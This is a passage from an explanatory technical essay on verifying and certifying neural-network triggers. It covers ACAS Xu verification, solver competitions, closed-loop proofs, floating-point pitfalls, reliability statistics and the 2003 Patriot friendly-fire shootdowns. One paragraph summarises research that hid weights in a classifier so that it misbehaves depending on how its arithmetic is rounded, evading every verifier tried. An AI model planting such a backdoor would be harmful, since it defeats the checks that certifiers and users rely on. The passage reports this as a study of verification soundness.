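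Their proof turns one of these puzzles into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single unit can evaluate the clause:

1 − max(0, 1 − (a + (1 − b) + c))

For each clause, the network computes 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 if none is. It adds up these results, so its output can equal the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. A few more units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

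The theorem is about the worst case, which includes networks built to encode puzzles, so it does not show that a particular trained relay is hard to verify. Over a limited set of inputs, many units may always output zero or always output a positive value, and a verifier does not need to split those into cases. The theorem also does not show that networks are harder to verify than written rules. Checking whether any combination of conditions could make a large rule set trip on a healthy line is the same kind of puzzle. Rule sets are usually easier to check because people keep them small and divide them into parts.

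An assessor can confirm a counterexample by running the network once. A verifier's report that no counterexample exists can be much harder to check, because the proof may involve millions of cases and nobody knows how to make every such proof short.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues built the verifier Reluplex to examine a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had trained 45 networks to imitate a large lookup table. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Each has 300 units in six layers, whereas earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units.

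Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily lets a unit's output differ from the value its input requires, then repairs the mismatch. It splits the unit into two cases only after five repairs. Once it had split about a tenth of the units, the tightened bounds often determined which case applied to the rest. Reluplex solved all eight simple test problems within a four-hour limit, while no general-purpose solver solved more than three.

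The main experiment covered ten properties. The table groups some of them.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved | 11 hours |
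| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| Consistent advice in three other regions (three properties) | 1 each | Proved | 83 hours |

The slowest of the single-network proofs took 50 hours and about 550,000 splits, far fewer than the 2^300 cases, or about 10^90, that 300 units could in principle have required. The violation after "weak left" was a real disagreement with the lookup table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

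### What solvers could do by 2026

Researchers now compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams. The problems still include the ACAS Xu networks, but each tool now gets 116 seconds per question instead of hours or days.

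The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound and runs on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers produced in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108 solved. A deliberately minimal verifier solved 1,551.

The networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but size alone is a poor guide to how hard a proof is. For the big image classifiers, X is often tiny. A typical question is whether the answer stays the same if every pixel changes by at most 2 parts in 255. A relay's developers would want a proof over its whole operating domain, which leaves many more units undecided. Even proofs about small image changes can be hard. In a trial with 60,000 questions and a limit of 1,000 seconds each, α,β-CROWN ran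 out of time on 5 percent overall and on 14 percent for one network, even though the designers had trained all six networks to be provably robust.

Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. The winner had one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, the tools in second and third place had none, and the fourth-placed tool had 94. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they can detect a false "proof" only if another tool finds a counterexample. They have added some problems with known answers, and in the longer term they want verifiers to output proofs that other software can check. An assessor could then rely on a simple checking program instead of a large, fast-changing solver.

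A correct proof about a network does not guarantee that the trigger is safe. The proved property may not capture what people want, something outside the network may undermine that property, and the device may not compute exactly what the verifier analysed.

### Writing down the property

Designers often choose a network because nobody could state the rule. If engineers had an exact formula for which current waveforms come from an electric arc, they could program it into the relay instead of training an arc detector. Without one, they cannot use a verifier to prove that the detector recognises every arc.

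Even experts who know a system well can state the wrong property. The violation by 35 ACAS Xu networks first looked serious but was later judged acceptable, because the mistake was in the requirement. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so they may keep recommending a turn when the intruder is already far away. The other properties mostly describe clear-cut encounters and leave much of the input space without any requirement.

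The usual reply is that engineers can state limits even when they cannot state the whole rule. For example, proving that a relay never trips below its pickup setting would rule out a class of false triggers, though it would not show that the relay is good overall. Where a network replaces an existing table, the table can serve as the specification, and some designs match it exactly.

Another option is to prove robustness, meaning that small changes to a given input do not change the answer. Katz and colleagues checked for this in one ACAS Xu network around five chosen inputs, and found counterexamples near some of them. Proving robustness does not require a rule for the right answer, but for the same reason the proof cannot rule out that the network gives the same wrong answer for an input and its neighbours.

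Properties that compare two runs of the network are more useful for a relay. A verifier can try to prove that if a network trips at one current after a given time, it also trips at every higher current after the same time. The IEC curve has this property. It is easy to prove for the miniature network, because raising M can only raise h₁, which adds to the score, and lower h₂, which subtracts from it. A similar argument shows that extra time never turns a trip into no trip.

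Together, these two facts make an ordinary test much more informative. If the relay does not trip when held at the pickup current for 60 seconds, it cannot trip at any lower current for any shorter time. The miniature network fails this test after 3.2 seconds, so the test would have exposed its flaw. The competition's standard format could not express comparisons between runs until the version adopted in 2026, and the extended track included 50 problems on the monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks.

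A proof about the network covers only properties of the numbers that enter it. If the input is a camera image, even the condition "there is a stopped car 20 metres ahead" is hard to define in terms of pixels. Engineers can instead require that the vehicle stop before it hits the obstacle, but whether it does depends on more than the network.

### From single decisions to the closed loop

The proofs so far are open-loop, meaning they concern the network's output for one input at a time. But a trigger changes the system it observes. When a relay trips, current shifts to other lines, whose relays then receive inputs that depend on the first decision. A collision-avoidance network might recommend a weak left turn, then a weak right, then a weak left again. Each recommendation could satisfy every open-loop property while the aircraft flies almost straight towards the intruder. Katz and colleagues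 left it to future work to prove that following the networks' advice would avoid a collision.

A closed-loop proof includes the physical system. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe it with an equation that updates the state x, such as the positions and speeds of two cars, at each time step:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + δ(F(xₖ) + B u(xₖ) + εₖ)

In this equation, δ is the length of the step, F describes how the system moves by itself, u is the network's output, B specifies how that output affects the system, and ε is a disturbance within stated limits. The verifier starts with a set of initial states, computes a set that contains every state the system could reach one step later, and repeats. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered.

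Each computed set is usually larger than the true one, and the next step starts from the enlarged set, so the excess can grow until the proof fails. Using a separate range for each variable makes this worse because it discards the relationships between variables, as interval arithmetic did with x and y. Akinwande and colleagues' tool, CLIPPER, can instead carry straight-line formulas through the network and the physics across many steps. If the result is still too loose, CLIPPER splits the problem, including at states in the middle of the run.

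They tested CLIPPER on 12 standard problems. In four, simulations indicated that the controller violated its requirement, so the tool could only compute the reachable states. The table shows the other eight.

| Problem | State variables | Controller's hidden units | Period covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 | 5 s | Proved in 0.5 s |
| Stabilising a cart | 4 | 3 layers of 100 | 20 s | Proved in 0.7 s |
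| Controlling the attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 layers of 64 | 3 s | Proved in 3.5 s |
| Driving a car to a target | 4 | 1 layer of 500 | 10 s | Proved in 79 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | Proved in 865 s |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | Proved in 106 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s | Not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | Not proved |

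None of the five other tools in the comparison solved the last two problems either. The docking problem has only four state variables and simple linear physics, but it covers the longest period and a wide range of starting positions, so the number of variables is not the only obstacle. The two navigation controllers have the same size and task, but CLIPPER verified the one with robust training eight times faster than the other, and a competing tool, CORA, verified it 36 times faster. Developers can therefore make a proof easier by the way they train the network.

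In the cruise-control problem, the car ahead brakes hard, and the gap must never fall below 10 metres plus the distance travelled in 1.4 seconds. The verifier proves this for every starting position and speed in the stated ranges, which no number of simulations could do. But the proof assumes that the equations for the cars are exact. Most of the problems set the disturbance to zero, and all of them check the state only at discrete steps. Designers of conventional controllers rely on similar models, so those controllers share this weakness. Larger disturbances can be included, but they enlarge the computed sets and make a proof harder to obtain.

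A proof that covers a few seconds suits a braking manoeuvre but not a relay that may wait for years. Induction can remove the time limit. Engineers look for a set of safe states that the system, under the network's control, never leaves once it starts inside. The verifier has to check only that one step from any state in the set leads to a state in the same set. The 2026 competition included such problems, for control tasks with two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Finding a suitable set is the difficult part, and designers often train a second network to propose one.

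Policies that take camera images are even harder to verify. Akinwande and colleagues also examined an emergency braking system that receives images. Since nobody can write an equation for what a camera sees, a second network generates an image for each distance to the obstacle, and the proof covers only images that this network can produce. Cai, Fan and Bak had earlier divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. For one controller, 3,868 cells remained undecided after 374 hours of computing on graphics processors, meaning that simulation had found no crash in them but the verifier had not proved them safe.

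CLIPPER settled 1,116 cells and left 2,752 undecided. Of the settled cells, 1,105 needed only a physical argument that the car would stop in time even if the network never braked. Analyzing the network settled just 11 more. Closed-loop proof is becoming practical for controllers with a few numerical inputs, but the hardest part of the problem remained almost entirely unsolved for this camera-based system.

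### From real numbers to deployed code

Most verifiers analyze a policy as if it computed with real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Computers usually store numbers in a floating-point format with a fixed number of digits and round after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0, because 2^24 + 1 is rounded to 2^24. The 64-bit format gives the correct answer, 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

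Such errors can invalidate a proof. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) adjusted the brightness of an image until a verifier could only just prove that no small change would alter an image classifier's answer. They then searched near the point where the proof was tightest, making random changes of about two ten-millionths to the pixels. They found images within the permitted range that the deployed program classified differently, which the verifier had ruled out. Different ways of computing the same network required different counterexamples.

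Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) generalised the problem in *No Soundness in the Real World*. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. They proved that a verifier can be sound for a network computed with real numbers and still fail to cover the outputs of the deployed network. They also hid small groups of weights in a network that recognises handwritten digits, which made it behave normally or maliciously depending on how the computer rounded or ordered its sums. On one graphics processor, an altered network classified 98 percent of images correctly when it received ten at once, but only 0.1 percent when it received them one at a time. All ten verifier set-ups they tried missed the version that reacted to numerical precision.

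Both papers assume someone who is trying to cause a failure, either by choosing the inputs or by tampering with the network. For an honestly trained relay, rounding errors are usually tiny, and developers can allow for them with a margin. If they show that the deployed score never differs from the real-number score by more than 0.001, and prove that the real-number score stays below −0.001 on healthy current, then the deployed relay cannot trip on healthy current. They could not show the first of these for the sabotaged networks, whose enormous hidden weights would make the worst-case rounding bound large. Developers have to get the margin from this kind of worst-case analysis because they cannot safely guess it from the errors they observe.

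They can also make the deployed computation more predictable. Szász and colleagues note that bound propagation is sound in practice if it matches the device's precision, rounding and exact order of operations. This is easier on a small relay processor that always runs the same instructions in the same order than on a graphics processor. Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks, which avoid floating-point errors. Developers must then verify the quantised version, with its rounded weights.

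The most thorough answer is to verify the program code. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show why with the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of ReLU. In real numbers, it never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, the function gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029. The drop is far too small to matter to most relays, but it means that a proof of monotonicity in real numbers does not hold for the code.

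Code-level tools cannot yet handle networks of useful size. Manino and colleagues gave eight software verifiers 912 small C programs, with 15 minutes and 15 gigabytes of memory for each. On average, a verifier answered 11 percent correctly and 3 percent incorrectly, and gave no answer for the rest. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but it also reported 121 faults that did not exist. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no incorrect ones.

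The average success rate was 42 percent for single network layers but only 3 percent for control networks with two layers of 64 to 256 units, which are similar in size to many controllers in the closed-loop tests. Progress has also been uneven. ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 of the programs and gave ten wrong answers, while its 2026 version solved 114 and gave none.

Developers can prove things about a very small trigger's code more simply, by running it on every possible input. Manino and colleagues established the right answers for some of their single-input functions this way, since a 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible values. If a relay converts M and d to 12-bit numbers, it has 16.8 million possible inputs. At a million runs per second, its developers could try them all in 17 seconds on the actual processor, so the proof would apply directly to the device. But with five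 such inputs it would take more than 36,000 years, and a learned relay that reads dozens of voltage and current samples has vastly more combinations, so its developers can test only a small selection.

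## How much testing and service experience can show

When developers can't read a trigger's conditions or prove enough about them, they can still run it and count its failures. They can then use probability theory to estimate from that count how often the trigger will fail in future, provided that future circumstances resemble those of the test.

### The price of a small failure rate

Suppose a trigger fails with probability p in any given hour, independently of the other hours. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is

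(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

To claim with 95 percent confidence that a trigger's hourly failure rate is below p, a tester needs about 3/p hours without a failure. A trigger with failure rate p has a probability of e^(−pn) of running n hours without failing, and this falls to 5 percent when pn = ln 20, or about 3. If the trigger fails once during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7/p hours.

| Claimed failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With one unit | With 1,000 units |
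|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10^-5 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10^-7 | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| 10^-9 | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The last row is a real target for civil airliners, which must have fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini did not think the target unreasonable, because an aircraft has many critical systems.

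A trigger needs a separate claim for each kind of error. False triggers can happen in any hour of service, but missed triggers can happen only when a trigger is needed, so for missed triggers n is the number of real demands, not hours. Suppose 1,000 relays run for a year without error and each meets one fault. Their 8.8 million hours of service support a false-trigger rate below about 3.4 × 10^-7 per hour, but their 1,000 faults support only a miss rate below 3 in 1,000.

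### Two papers from 1993

Two pairs of researchers made this argument about ordinary software long before anyone proposed learned triggers. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a flight system whose allowed probability of failure is 10^-9 in a ten-hour mission. If 10,000 copies of a system that just met this limit ran side by side, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

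They also asked whether finding and fixing bugs could shorten the wait. In one experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed its first six bugs. If that trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

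Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that after t hours without failure, an observer with no other knowledge of the system should put the chance of another s failure-free hours at t/(t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, in which 16 days of testing could be enough even for their target because the system receives an input only once a month and a tester can try one every tenth of a second. They doubted that many real-time systems were like this, but a relay can be tested this way for missed triggers because faults are rare and a simulator can produce them quickly. At a million runs per second, the miniature relay network could be tested on 3 billion simulated faults in 50 minutes.

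In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts then concern the simulator and the program that judges whether each answer is right. If the simulator never produces a certain kind of fault, 3 billion successes provide no evidence about that kind of fault.

### What rule-based triggers relied on instead

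Testing alone never showed that rule-based triggers met such targets either. The airliner target formally excluded software faults, and DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, accepted evidence of careful development instead. IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely low failure rates, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes. Some targets also became stricter. Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor had to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, compared with one in 10 million for a reactor 20 years earlier.

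In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can attach a failure rate to software in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He is replying to engineers who conclude that nobody should ever do so. He also warns that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest that reading and analysis are better described as evidence for the "probability of perfection", the chance that the software has no relevant faults. Two engineers who compare the short program for an overcurrent relay with the IEC formula might reasonably become 99 percent sure that the program is correct. Testing then only has to address the remaining 1 percent of doubt. A learned policy loses most of this evidence, and if it makes even one mistake in its final test, its probability of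 perfection is zero.

### What is different about learned policies

A failure rate holds only for the mix of conditions in the test. The miniature network trips falsely when healthy load at half the pickup stays steady for more than 3.75 seconds. Suppose the load on the test lines fluctuates so much that this happens only once in 10 million hours. The relay will then probably complete 3 million hours without a false trip, which supports a rate below 10^-6 per hour. If a new factory causes the same steady load once every 1,000 hours, the relay will trip falsely at a thousand times the claimed limit. Test results for a written rule depend on conditions in the same way, but the IEC formula rules out this error.

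Retraining can also make a network less reliable. Even for ordinary software, Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability, and that only a long failure-free run afterwards can restore confidence. In the miniature network, the training step that corrected a missed fault also brought the false trip forward to 3.06 seconds. On a line where healthy load stays steady for up to 3.5 seconds, the new network might trip falsely on its first day, even though the old one could have run for a million hours without a false trip.

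If the relays stored their inputs, developers can recover some of the lost evidence by replaying the million hours through the new network. This works for false triggers because a relay that does not trip leaves the current unchanged. It works less well for collision avoidance, where different advice would have led to a different encounter. Developers must keep these recordings out of the training data, or the replay is no longer an independent test.

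The calculation also assumes that inputs arise by chance, but an adversary chooses them. A radar track that fools an air-defence battery may occur by accident only once in a billion hours, so it hardly affects the measured failure rate, but an enemy who discovers it can fly it every day. Attackers can exploit written rules too, for instance by staying just below a threshold, but designers can anticipate this by reading the rule. With a network, designers have to search for weaknesses. Adaptive stress testing can help them by steering a simulator toward failures, but because it seeks failures out, the number it finds doesn't show how often they would occur in service.

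### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a network can perform on new cases than on the cases its developers have measured. It holds with a stated confidence, provided that all the cases come independently from the same source. For a network that the developers fixed before the test, a simple version is

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

Here m is the number of test cases and δ is the chance that the bound is wrong. With 10,000 cases and a δ of 0.05, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

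Developers cannot use this formula on the training cases, because training chose the weights to fit those cases. They can fix this by making the bound hold for every network that training could have produced. If there are N such networks, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(N/δ). A network with 13,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2^416,000 possible versions, so with 13 million training cases the margin is 10.5 percentage points. With 7 million weights and the same data, the margin is 244 points. Error rates cannot exceed 100 percent, so this second bound is true but useless, which researchers call "vacuous".

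Researchers have replaced ln N with subtler measures of a network's complexity. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) calls accurate measures essential, because adding more data brings diminishing returns. MLEAP, a research project on learning assurance commissioned by EASA, tried several such bounds on real aviation networks. The table uses figures from EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* to show the range of four of these bounds after training. Each figure is an upper limit on the gap in average error, on the scale used in training, and must be well below 1 to be useful.

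| Task | Weights | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for drones (ACAS Xu) | About 13,000 | 0.008 to 0.1 |
| Finding damage in photographs of aircraft | 7 million | 15 to 4,642 |
| Transcribing air traffic control speech | 310 million | 7 to 16,425 |

*MLEAP Final report* (Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the bounds can be precise for moderately sized networks but are inconclusive for deep ones. The collision-avoidance networks had an unusual advantage because each had more than 13 million examples from a table that already contained the right answers. Even for them, a small average error does not guarantee the right advice. The scores of two pieces of advice can differ by as little as 1 percent, so a slight error may reverse their order.

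The team also tried to design a network around the bounds. For a practice task of recognising clothes in small pictures, they shrank a network to about 425,000 weights. One bound fell from 14.4 to 0.8, while accuracy on the test pictures fell from 91 to 89 percent. Adding 0.8 to the training error of about 0.2 gives 1.0, which on their scale guarantees only that the network assigns the correct item an average probability of about 37 percent. That guarantee is far weaker than the measured performance.

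A fresh test set avoids the complexity problem. If a network of any size makes no mistakes on 13 million new, independent cases, the zero-failure calculation puts its error rate below about 2.3 in 10 million. Generalisation bounds are therefore most useful for comparing designs before training, or when developers cannot spare enough data for a separate test.

Neither method works if conditions in service differ from those in the data. Cima and colleagues therefore consider any performance guarantee to depend on live inputs fitting the distribution identified during development. Belkacem and colleagues recommend supplementing the bounds with simulation, analysis of individual errors and conformal prediction, which gives a range of answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency. These additions would help an assessor understand a network's weaknesses, but they do not make it possible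 to demonstrate a rate of 10^-9.

### Adding prior evidence

A Bayesian calculation can combine test results with other reasons for confidence. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) point out that more evidence can increase confidence in a claim about reliability but will rarely remove all doubt. A conservative calculation includes the remaining doubt and uses the worst case consistent with it.

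Suppose that assessors are 90 percent sure that a trigger will never miss a fault in its operating domain. They make no assumption about the other 10 percent, where it misses each fault with some unknown probability p. After n faults without a miss, the probability that it misses the next one is

0.1 p(1 − p)^n / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − p)^n)

For n = 1,000, the result is 0.00004 if p is 1 in 1,000. It is much smaller if p is 1 in 100, because the trigger would almost certainly have failed already. It is also much smaller if p is 1 in 100,000, because failures would then be rare. The result is largest when p is close to 1/n, so the assessors can claim a risk of at most about 1 in 25,000 without knowing p. If they were only 50 percent sure at the start, they could claim a risk of at most about 1 in 3,600.

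This is a large gain for 1,000 tests, but the assessors have to justify the 90 percent, perhaps by citing the development process's record. Littlewood and Strigini estimate the chance that the next project will succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2) if all n earlier ones did. That gives 95 percent after 20 successes but only 75 percent after two. A new process such as learning assurance starts with a short record. Littlewood and Strigini also found that combining a good record with a long failure-free test brings some improvement, but not a dramatic one.

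Formal verification can provide a better starting point for a narrow claim. A network that sometimes misses faults may still be perfect in never tripping below its pickup, and a proof could make assessors very confident of that. How confident they can be depends on how often proofs turn out to be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collected such figures. Verifier competitions now provide some, but the figures vary widely from tool to tool.

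### Lower targets and independent backups

Another response is to require less reliability from the learned policy and add an independent backup. If a learned relay and its backup each miss one fault in 1,000, both will miss the same fault only once in a million. Testers need about 3,000 faults to support the claim for each relay, but about 3 million to support the combined claim directly. The backup reduces only missed faults, because either relay can still trip falsely by itself. Using three relays and requiring two to agree makes both kinds of error rarer.

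The one-in-a-million figure holds only if the relays fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption on 27 programs written to the same specification. As Butler and Finelli recount, the programs failed on about 0.07 percent of a million inputs on average, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. If the backup misses one in ten of the faults that the learned relay misses, the pair misses one fault in 10,000, a hundred times the original estimate.

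Two networks that learn from the same examples will probably share some gaps, so a backup that uses other measurements and written rules is a better choice. Even then, no feasible test can show extreme independence. Butler and Finelli describe three programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours. If they were independent, two of them would fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If two actually failed together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. A modest target for the whole system is easier to support, since about 30,000 representative faults are enough to show that a pair misses fewer than one in 10,000.

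Authorities can also accept a modest target without a backup. Littlewood and Strigini suggest setting less stringent requirements for some systems, at least early in their service, and openly treating this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. In 1993 they had given the example of robotic surgery, where even a moderately dependable machine might reduce risk because human surgeons often fail. Similarly, if an existing relay misses one fault in 50, a learned relay that misses fewer than one in 1,000 could be a clear improvement, as long as it does not cause too many false trips.

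## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. People had written the criteria the batteries used to distinguish missiles from aircraft, and investigators could read those criteria afterwards. The accidents are therefore a test of whether rules that people can read are also safe.

Patriot's mission in that war was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense. A battery could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal, but Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft.

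### A Tornado that matched the criteria for a missile

On the night of 22 March, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF board of inquiry, describes what followed in detail.

The Tornado had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The battery's computer compared the path of each object on its radar with stored criteria, and the descending Tornado matched the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The crew's screen showed such a missile coming directly towards them.

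The battery also sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The Tornado did not answer in Mode 4, and nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery. The lack of a reply was one of the criteria for classifying a target as a missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence. They launched an interceptor, which killed the pilot and the navigator.

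The board listed eight contributory factors. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but not to identify false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it. They could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the US. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, adds that the crew could have entered narrower criteria by hand if the battalion had told them to.

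Accounts differ on how much the Tornado's own equipment was to blame. US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to a failure of the IFF equipment and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, mentions press reports that the airmen had failed to switch the equipment on. The RAF board rejected that explanation, concluding that the navigator had not disabled the equipment and that the most likely cause was a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. The board thought a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shootdown, but that several other things might have prevented it too.

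The battery's operating mode is less clear. The RAF board uses "autonomously" to describe the battery's isolation from headquarters, not automatic fire. Its account of a crew that launched the missile and could have delayed fits semi-automatic mode. But Hawley implies that Patriot units were already using automatic mode, and the Defense Science Board calls the operating protocol in this war "largely automatic". Both accounts could be right if units had enabled automatic fire only against ballistic missiles, but the RAF board's summary does not settle this. The Tornado shootdown is best treated as a case of people acting on a computer's mistaken classification.

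Sources differ even on how much time the crew had. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report for the Army Research Laboratory, gives less than 10 seconds. Their figures may measure different intervals.

### An order to get ready

FlightGlobal (2004) reported that a Patriot radar locked onto a US F-16 on 25 March and that the pilot fired a missile at the radar. The pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy one, but nobody was hurt.

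After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby, as Hawley recounts in *Patriot Wars*. A battery could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. For a track that the computer had classified as a hostile missile, the two settings combined as follows.

| Launchers | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
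|---|---|---|
| Standby | No launch | No launch |
| Ready | Launch if an operator authorises it | Launch unless an operator stops it |

Just after midnight on 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying south from a bombing mission over Baghdad. An American radar plane reported them as friendly, according to CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses US military operations. Patriot's computers did not match that report with their own tracks and listed the aircraft as unknown.

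Then a Patriot battery near Karbala reported an incoming ballistic missile. A second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The battalion's command centre displayed a missile track too. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that these reports made the operators "increasingly confident". But the batteries used the same kind of radar and the same logic, so whatever misled one could easily mislead the other.

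The tactical director at the command centre gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, this officer only wanted to prepare for a launch, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The order therefore had the effect shown in the bottom right of the table. Two interceptors launched and destroyed one of the F/A-18s, killing its pilot. Riggs reports that an operator could have called up data showing whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but the interceptors had launched before anyone checked.

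Hawley attributes the missile track to electromagnetic interference, which would mean there was no object where the computer had placed the missile. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that when several Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile trajectories. On this account, the interceptor's own radar, which it uses for the last part of its flight, found no missile but did find the F/A-18. CNA describes a simpler error, in which the computer misclassified the F/A-18 itself.

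The difference matters for certification. If CNA is right, the classification logic was at fault, as with the Tornado. If Hawley is right, that logic may have worked as intended on a false input, and nobody could have found the problem by reading it. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so the question may stay open.

After this second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to ask permission, so the change largely took Patriot out of the war, though luckily no more missiles came.

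### Two errors in 41,000 flights

The Patriot force had up to 40 US fire units and 22 from coalition partners. In 30 days it engaged nine ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board counts eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The two shootdowns of friendly aircraft bring the total to 11 engagements, of which 18 percent were false triggers. Ding gets 25 percent by counting three incidents in 12 engagements, but the third is the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot battery did not fire.

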